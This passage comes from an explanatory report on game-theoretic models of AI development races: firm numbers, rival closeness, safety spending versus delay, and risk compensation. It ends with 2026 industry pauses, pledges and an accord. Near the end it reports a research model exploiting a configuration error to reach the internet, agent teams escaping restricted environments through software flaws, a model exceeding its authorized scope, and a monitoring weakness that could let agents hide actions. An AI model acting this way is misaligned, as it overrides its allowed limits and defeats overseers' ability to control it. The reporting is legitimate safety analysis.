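| 3 | 28 | 21 | −0.05 | −0.84 |
| 4 | 33 | 23 | −0.15 | −0.92 |
| 5 | 37 | 24 | −0.21 | −0.97 |
| 10 | 44 | 26 | −0.32 | −1.06 |

The critical number of firms here lies between two and three. With three firms, each expects to lose 0.05 if it wins and 0.84 if a rival wins, so it still wants to be first. Dropping out would leave a firm worse off because the other two would keep racing. It would expect to lose 0.67, compared with 0.58 if it stayed.

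This resembles Tan's cancellation effect, in which the harm from a catastrophe drops out of the decision to deploy. But here the harm still restrains each firm, because a firm can make its own AI safer by moving resources from speed to safety. The example also suggests the first few rivals matter most. Adding a third firm raises the risk by four percentage points, while going from five firms to ten raises it by only two.

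In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

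A new competitor can also make the race safer if it is careful enough. UChicago Harris reports that a government-sponsored project that put safety first could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more cautious. Rivals should also slow down if one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly. In Gan's model, however, one lab's restraint doesn't always lead its rivals to slow down.

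### Labs that bring their own computing power

In Gan's working paper, every lab has its own computing power, so a new lab adds to the industry's total. With his illustrative numbers, labs still hurry more when there are more of them. They put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research when there are two labs, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent, the most the model allows, when there are four.

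Adding a lab raises the hurdle, which is the reduction in hazard a lab needs before it will accept another month of delay. The hurdle is 5.0 percent a month with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. It rises because each lab counts a smaller share of the danger it creates and has one more rival whose chance of winning the prize it can take.

This result depends on Gan's assumption, in his main version, that the industry's total hazard at a given research share is the same for any number of labs. When a fourth lab enters, each lab contributes a quarter of that hazard instead of a third, so the newcomer makes the other three less dangerous. Gan chose this assumption to isolate the labs' incentives, and he says it doesn't estimate how a real newcomer would change the risk.

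Gan also considers a version in which each lab has its own fixed hazard, equal to a third of the three-lab total. The table compares the two versions. He doesn't list the figures for the fixed-hazard version, so its values for two, four and five labs are approximate and interpolated from his other results.

| Labs | Research share, industry hazard fixed (%) | Catastrophe (%) | Research share, hazard per lab fixed (%) | Catastrophe (%) |
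|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 53 | 34 | 55 |
| 3 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| 4 | 95 | 81 | 43 | 83 |
| 5 | 95 | 81 | 34 | 87 |

With a fixed hazard per lab, research peaks at three labs and then falls, but total risk keeps rising because a catastrophe can start in more places. The third prediction therefore holds for risk in both versions, but for different reasons. With four labs, the risk is about the same in both versions, even though labs in one spend more than twice as much of their computing power on research as labs in the other.

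Labs spend less of their computing power on research when there are more than three of them, because Gan gives every surviving lab the same value B, however many there are. Each newcomer therefore makes the industry more valuable, and the prize falls from half of what a lab can expect with three labs to three eighths with five. If the prize stayed at half of the industry's value, the hurdle with four labs would rise to about 9.2 percent, and each lab would spend more than 75 percent of its computing power on research. A newcomer that only divides the existing market is therefore worse for safety than one that enlarges it.

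The models differ mainly in what they hold constant when a competitor joins:

| Model | Resources | Danger | Effect of more competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, public information | None, only a random capability | Comes from the winner alone | The lead shrinks, so the winner is less careful |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Fixed for the industry | Depends on safety spending | More of the pool goes into speed |
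| Gan, main version | Fixed per lab | Fixed for the industry at a given research share | Each lab races harder |
| Gan, second version | Fixed per lab | Fixed per lab at a given research share | Beyond three labs, each races less hard, but total risk rises |

A merger between two AI companies combines their chips and staff, so the fixed-pool model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues fits it better. A new company entering with fresh capital is closer to Gan's second version. Fewer competitors are better in both models, but neither includes the lower prices and other benefits that customers get from competition.

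More competition can also lead to too much waiting. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. If being first brings a large advantage, firms deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait to see how a rival's deployment turns out, and if every firm prefers to wait, fewer enter than would maximize their joint profits.

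### Close rivals in races with an end

Decades before the 2013 model, economists studied how the closeness of rivals affects innovation contests. Their answers depend on whether a firm that falls behind can still win.

Fudenberg, one of the two economists behind *Racing to Ruin*, worked on this question in the 1980s. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) found that a follower should drop out of a patent race, however small the leader's lead, if the leader can make sure of staying ahead until the end. Suppose a patent takes ten steps and one firm is a single step ahead. If the leader sees each of the follower's moves and can always match them, the follower will pay for nine or ten steps of research and still come second, so it should stop now.

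This changes if the follower can leapfrog the leader through a breakthrough the leader doesn't see coming. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found that the follower stays in the race only if it has a real hope of becoming the favorite, even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. At the AI frontier, the lead on Epoch's index has changed hands often, so leapfrogging is possible and a small lead gives rivals little reason to give up.

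In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) made progress depend on luck as well as effort. One of their models is a tug-of-war that can go back and forth for a long time and ends only when one firm is far enough ahead. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. The follower is discouraged because it has to make up lost ground before it can gain anything. This gives the leader an extra reason to push on, since a wider gap will discourage the follower further.

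Laggards don't always give way. Doraszelski (2003) cited Celera Genomics, a company that started behind the public Human Genome Project and, by his account, beat it to a draft of the human genome in 2000. He argued that existing models could not explain this, because in some of them a firm's accumulated knowledge had no effect on its strategy, and in others the laggard gave way.

### Contests that never end

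*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers, 2001) models a race without a finish line. Firms keep improving their products forever, and a laggard has to draw level before it can take the lead. Competition is fiercest between level firms, so they earn little and each invests heavily to pull ahead. Fiercer competition also discourages laggards, because drawing level is worth less. In the model, the incentive to pull ahead usually outweighs this discouragement.

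They also found that a little imitation usually speeds up innovation because it brings firms level more often, while too much slows it by making a lead worthless. When AI developers copy each other's capabilities, leads become shorter and less attractive, but copying can also keep the developers level, which is when they compete hardest.

*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) shows that it is generally not true that firms compete hardest when they are closest. In its model, two firms innovate repeatedly, and the state of the contest is the difference between their numbers of innovations, which changes with both effort and luck. A firm invests when it is sufficiently far ahead, to secure a lasting lead, and when it is behind, to regain the lead and keep its position from getting worse.

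Both patterns can arise in an example where two firms improve their products step by step and neither can get more than two steps ahead. A firm's effort is the average number of steps it takes in a year, and an effort of x costs x²/2. The firms discount the future at 30 percent a year. In market A, a small lead wins most of the customers. In market B, customers switch only when one product is clearly better. The table gives each firm's yearly profit and its equilibrium effort.

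| Position | Profit, A | Effort, A | Profit, B | Effort, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps ahead | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One step ahead | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Level | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| One step behind | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Two steps behind | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.48 |

In market A, the two firms' combined effort is 1.90 when they are level, 1.44 when they are one step apart and 0.24 when they are two apart. A firm two steps behind has nearly given up, because the next step would add only 0.05 to its profit.

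In market B, combined effort is 0.88 at a tie and 1.05 when the firms are one step apart. Tied firms have little to gain from moving one step ahead. A firm one step ahead works hard to take the whole market, and a firm two steps behind works hard to get back into contention. This is the pattern Hörner describes.

Whether effort peaks at a tie therefore depends on how much of the reward comes with the first small lead and how much requires a decisive one. It also depends on how patient the firms are. If they discounted at 5 percent a year, their combined effort would peak at a tie in both markets, because a patient firm also values the first step for bringing it closer to the second.

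Followers may also have more than one way to innovate. Andrews, in *Two Ways to the Top*, models firms that can choose between methods of improving a product, one of which he calls "crazy". When the crazy method becomes cheaper, followers work harder if they are far behind and less hard if they are close. Falling far behind then hurts a follower less, and moving far ahead is less profitable for a leader.

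Experiments fit the escape story better than Hörner's. In *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008) had people play research contests without an end. In most versions, one player became the entrenched leader, and investment was highest when the players were close. The researchers found that this had little to do with a dislike of losing to a rival. They could explain it with a standard equilibrium model in which players usually, but not always, choose the better option.

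### From effort to safety

None of these innovation models includes a catastrophe. Effort in them costs money and produces better products, and economists usually want more of it. A firm that works harder may be less careful, or it may hire more researchers, including some who work on safety. Evidence that firms work hardest when they are tied therefore doesn't show that safety is lowest then.

Fudenberg and Koh's stopping rule offers a way to connect the two, because in *Racing to Ruin* a firm continues as long as the proportional gain in profit exceeds the danger. Suppose that a firm's rival has stopped for good, that research costs nothing, and that the next step carries some one-time chance of a catastrophe that would end all profits. These are the largest chances the firm would accept:

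| Position | Market A (%) | Market B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 47 | 9 |
| One step ahead | 5 | 45 |

In market A, the firm is far more careful with a lead than without one, which matches the fourth prediction. In market B the opposite is true, because a firm with a small lead can nearly double its profit by making that lead decisive. In a market like B, the danger is greatest when one developer is slightly ahead and believes that one more advance would win it the market.

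Market shares that follow a logit contest behave more like market A. In the earlier example of two firms that divide a fixed income, suppose one firm has stopped. If its rival is level with it, the rival would continue until the hazard reached 15 percent a year. A rival one year ahead would stop at about 13 percent, and one five years ahead at 5.5 percent. Firms here are less careful when they are close, but only a long lead makes much difference.

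The results are similar for payoffs in Gan's model. When three labs are tied, finishing a month earlier is worth 2.5 percent of a lab's expected payoff. For a lab one year ahead of two tied rivals, a month is worth 2.1 percent, and for a lab two years ahead, 1.3 percent. The trailing labs also gain less from a month than they would in a three-way tie. Their gain is 2.3 percent when the leader is one year ahead and 1.8 percent when it is two years ahead.

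The incentive happens to peak exactly at a tie because of the numbers Gan uses. In his formula, a month is worth most to a lab with a one-third chance of winning, which is each lab's chance when three are level. With only two labs and the same prize, a follower with a one-third chance has more reason to hurry than it would at a tie, where a month is worth 2.25 percent.

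## Safety spending as distinct from slower development

A developer can make its AI systems safer by spending more on safety or by developing them more slowly. For example, one company might hire 100 safety researchers and still release its next AI system on time, while another might hire nobody and postpone its release by six months. Recent race models without a finish line predict that competing developers often go too fast. They are much less useful for judging whether developers also spend too little on safety, because in most of them developers don't choose how much to spend.

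In practice, many precautions take both money and time. Askell and colleagues point out that spending money on safety also slows a company down if it could have used the same money to develop faster. Other precautions don't delay development but make a product less useful or less profitable. For example, a carmaker can limit the speed of its self-driving cars, and a software company can refuse to build a facial recognition system that clients could use to violate civil liberties.

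### Which models let developers choose safety

Developers choose their own safety effort in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. They also do so in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which studies how the price of computing power affects developers that pay for both safety and performance. According to its summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, spending on safety makes a disaster less likely, while spending on performance makes a developer more competitive. The performance a developer gives up for safety is called the "safety tax".

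| Model | What developers choose | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety level | Chosen, lowers the score |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Split between speed and safety | Chosen, takes resources from speed |
| *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* | Spending on performance and on safety | Chosen, takes money from performance |
| Han and colleagues | Careful or careless in each round | Chosen, but always slower |
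| Gan | Computing power for capability research | Fixed at 5 percent of computing power |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop for good | None |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Speed | Advances at a fixed rate |

Most models that let developers choose their safety effort have a finish line. The game by Han and colleagues is a partial exception, because the final prize hardly matters if the race is long enough. But in that game a careless team always both saves money and moves faster, so a team can't spend a lot on safety and still go fast. No model in the table lets developers choose speed and safety spending separately in an endless contest.

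In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms have no influence over safety research, so they can't underspend on safety. Faster safety progress favours restraint in this model but doesn't rule out a race. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance beyond the safety level, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

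### Why better safety research makes labs hurry

In Gan's working paper, delay reduces danger only because safety research continues in the meantime. With 5 percent of computing power going to safety, a year of research cuts the later hazard by 64 percent. If safety researchers learned nothing, labs would have no reason to slow down, whether they decided separately or together.

Raising the safety share s above 5 percent makes researchers learn faster, but with diminishing returns. Their speed, relative to the baseline, is

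0.5 + 0.5√(s/0.05).

Half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated computing power, so a lab that raises safety's share of its computing power from 5 to 25 percent, a fivefold increase, learns only 62 percent faster.

Gan first forces every lab to adopt a higher safety share, then separately makes safety research more or less productive at the original 5 percent share. All results in the table are percentages. The risks at unchanged speed for the two higher safety shares follow from Gan's formulas, and he reports the other figures himself.

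| Change | Risk if research stays at 50% | Research share when labs race | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 50 | 75 | 6 |
| Safety share of 10% | 65 | 59 | 68 | 5 |
| Safety share of 25% | 46 | 75 | 54 | 4 |
| Safety research 25% less productive | 86 | 95 | 89 | 7 |
| 25% more productive | 63 | 61 | 66 | 5 |
| 50% more productive | 51 | 78 | 59 | 4 |
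| Twice as productive | 32 | 95 | 44 | 4 |

Devoting 25 percent of computing power to safety lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent, partly because labs respond by racing faster. Another month of delay must still clear a racing lab's hurdle of 8.3 percent, but when safety improves, that month removes less danger because less is left. Labs therefore shift computing power from customers to capability research. When 25 percent goes to safety, they put all the rest there and would go faster still if they had more.

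The faster race explains only a small part of the remaining risk. If labs had kept their research at 50 percent, the risk would still be 46 percent, so their response adds about 8 percentage points. Most of the risk remains because extra computing power helps safety research only a little in this model and the labs still move quickly. A rule that delays every lab by a year, with safety spending left at 5 percent, does slightly better, with a risk of 47 percent.

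When safety research becomes more productive, racing labs lose 26 to 34 percent of the gain by going faster. Labs under a common rule also speed up, because they can then get the benefits of AI sooner at a lower risk, so going faster is not in itself evidence of underinvestment. When productivity rises by a quarter, these labs raise capability research from 0.06 to 0.22 percent of their computing power. Less productive safety research can also make labs hurry. At three quarters of the baseline productivity, another month teaches researchers so little that racing labs put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research.

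Safety spending reduces risk most when nothing else slows the labs down. Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk by 21 percentage points in a race, but by less than two under a common rule, where slow development has already removed most of the danger. A very high safety share would also slow development. If labs had to use half of their computing power for safety, they could put at most the other half into capability research. Doing so would leave none for customers, and Gan's formulas imply a risk of about 29 percent.

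These results favour delay over spending partly because of how Gan models safety research. Installed computing power grows eightfold during the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff, so a fixed safety share receives eight times as much by the end, but it still produces knowledge at the same rate. Labs in the model also earn nothing from serving customers, so if they could choose their safety share, they would move all the computing power used for customers into safety. The model therefore can't show whether real labs, which depend on revenue from customers, would choose to spend too little on safety.

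### When competition cancels a safety breakthrough

If researchers found a cheap way to align many AI systems and every company learned to use it, the systems that companies release a few years later might be just as risky as before. Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe modeled this problem in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents an interactive version of the model, which the group built with Trager.

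The explanation is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because an activity has become safer. Cyclists with helmets may ride a little faster, but they usually remain safer overall. AI companies have an additional reason to offset the safety gain by taking more risks, because a more capable product may win them the market.

An invented example shows how the whole gain can disappear. Two companies each choose a performance level p, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of their combined performance. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability p/K, where K measures the companies' safety knowledge. A company receives p if it wins without a disaster and nothing otherwise.

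If the two companies are level and one raises its performance by 1 percent, its prize grows by 1 percent and its chance of winning by half a percent, while its chance of avoiding a disaster falls by p/(K − p) percent. These effects balance at p = 0.6K, so the risk is 60 percent however much the companies know about safety. If they chose jointly, one company's gain in its chance of winning would be the other's loss, so they would settle on p = 0.5K, where the risk is 50 percent. The table also caps performance at 12.

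| Safety knowledge (K) | Performance, separate choice | Risk (%) | Performance, joint choice | Risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 5 | 50 |
| 20 | 12 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| 40 | 12 | 30 | 12 | 30 |

Doubling safety knowledge from 10 to 20 makes the systems twice as capable but no safer. Doubling it again halves the risk, because the companies can't use the second improvement to increase performance. Even if the companies decided together, they would use the first doubling entirely for performance, so constant risk doesn't prove that competition is the cause.

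Modeling Cooperation concludes from the model by Trager and colleagues that safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, since such companies may already be developing the most capable systems they can. Companies that are holding back can respond to a small improvement by taking more risk, which may cancel its benefit. In some versions of the model, a safety improvement even raises the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that probably don't hold in practice. The model also leaves out the possibility that a safety method lets companies build more capable systems than they otherwise could.

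In the invented example, the whole gain disappears below the limit, while labs in Gan's model give back only about a quarter to a third of it. Nobody has measured the effect for real AI developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that subsidizing the more safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably make AI safer unless they are much more safety-conscious than their competitors.

### The White House Accord

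On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, the document commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking into other systems;
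- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports.

The companies set the first deadlines at a meeting with administration officials on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then.

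The accord is voluntary. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. But Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could still act against a company that breaks its public commitments. The commission has already opened an investigation into several AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

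Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves companies free to develop as fast as they like. In his model, each lab still gains as much as before by arriving early, and turning the four layers into law would not change that. The audits could reduce risk by making labs spend more on safety or by making safety research more productive, but labs would offset part of that reduction by speeding up. Gan doesn't model the audits, so the paper offers no evidence on how well they would work.

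The argument assumes that the controls take no time. If an auditor found a serious flaw and the company stopped training to fix it, the audit would slow development even without an explicit speed limit. Similar delays at every company would leave their relative positions unchanged and so work like a weak common rule. But the accord only calls for companies to fix problems and doesn't require them to stop training in the meantime, so a company under pressure could keep training while it made the fixes.

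Companies may also find it legally easier to agree on safety controls than on speed. An agreement among competitors to slow down could look like a cartel, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The firm adds that even the accord's planned regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

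### Testing times, pledges and pauses

There are few public figures on what AI companies spend on safety, and the 5 percent in Gan's model is an assumption. The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team responsible never received that much. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety's share of its computing power would have shrunk as the company bought more chips.

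Testing times are a rough substitute for spending figures. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. This fits the prediction that competition makes developers less careful. But a company with better automated tests can do the same work in less time, so the number of days alone doesn't show how much less it learned about its models.

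In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is evidence of competitive pressure, since whether the company pauses now depends on its rivals' position. The change is also partly consistent with the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which a leader waits and a follower keeps racing. But in that model, firms that are level with each other also pause together if they are moderately beyond the safety level, and the revised policy contains no such promise.

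Later in 2026, both companies held back some of their work:

| Announced or reported | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
| August 31 | Anthropic | Training environments with higher risks | Several weeks |
| September 25 | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
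| September 28 | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws and resumed training on October 1. The pause combined delay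 with extra safety work, and its effect on risk depends on how good the repairs were.

Outside checks give some reason for doubt. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

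In September, Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Such evaluators could make restraint easier, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, if they are allowed to report what they see. The pledges don't commit either company to a particular speed of development or level of safety spending.

A pause after an incident is only weak evidence against racing, because a company that cares only about its own profit may pause too. Under the rule in *Racing to Ruin*, a company that expects another year of development to raise its profit by 20 percent continues if it estimates the hazard at 10 percent a year. If an incident raises that estimate to 30 percent, the company stops, whatever its rivals do. A company may also pause to protect its reputation, avoid lawsuits or repair a model that customers couldn't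 safely use.

A lab also loses little by pausing for a week or two. In Gan's baseline, 11 days of delay lowers its expected payoff by about 1 percent through discounting and worse odds of winning the prize. In a racing equilibrium, the resulting fall in danger almost exactly offsets that loss. A pause of a year would be much stronger evidence of restraint.

The end of OpenAI's September pause is more informative. OpenAI resumed training after repairing its systems, and its public explanation did not tie the decision to what its rivals were doing. This fits a company responding to its own security problems better than one waiting for rivals to slow down too. Companies that paused before an incident, or stayed paused only as long as their rivals did, would be clearer evidence for the kind of cooperation that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

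Even complete spending data would not show that companies underinvest in safety, because nobody observes what they would choose if they decided jointly. Higher safety spending can also leave most of the danger in place. In Gan's model, labs that double their safety share to 10 percent still run a 68 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 5 percent if a common rule also slows them down. And a company could cut its safety budget without becoming less careful if better tools let its researchers do the same work for less money.
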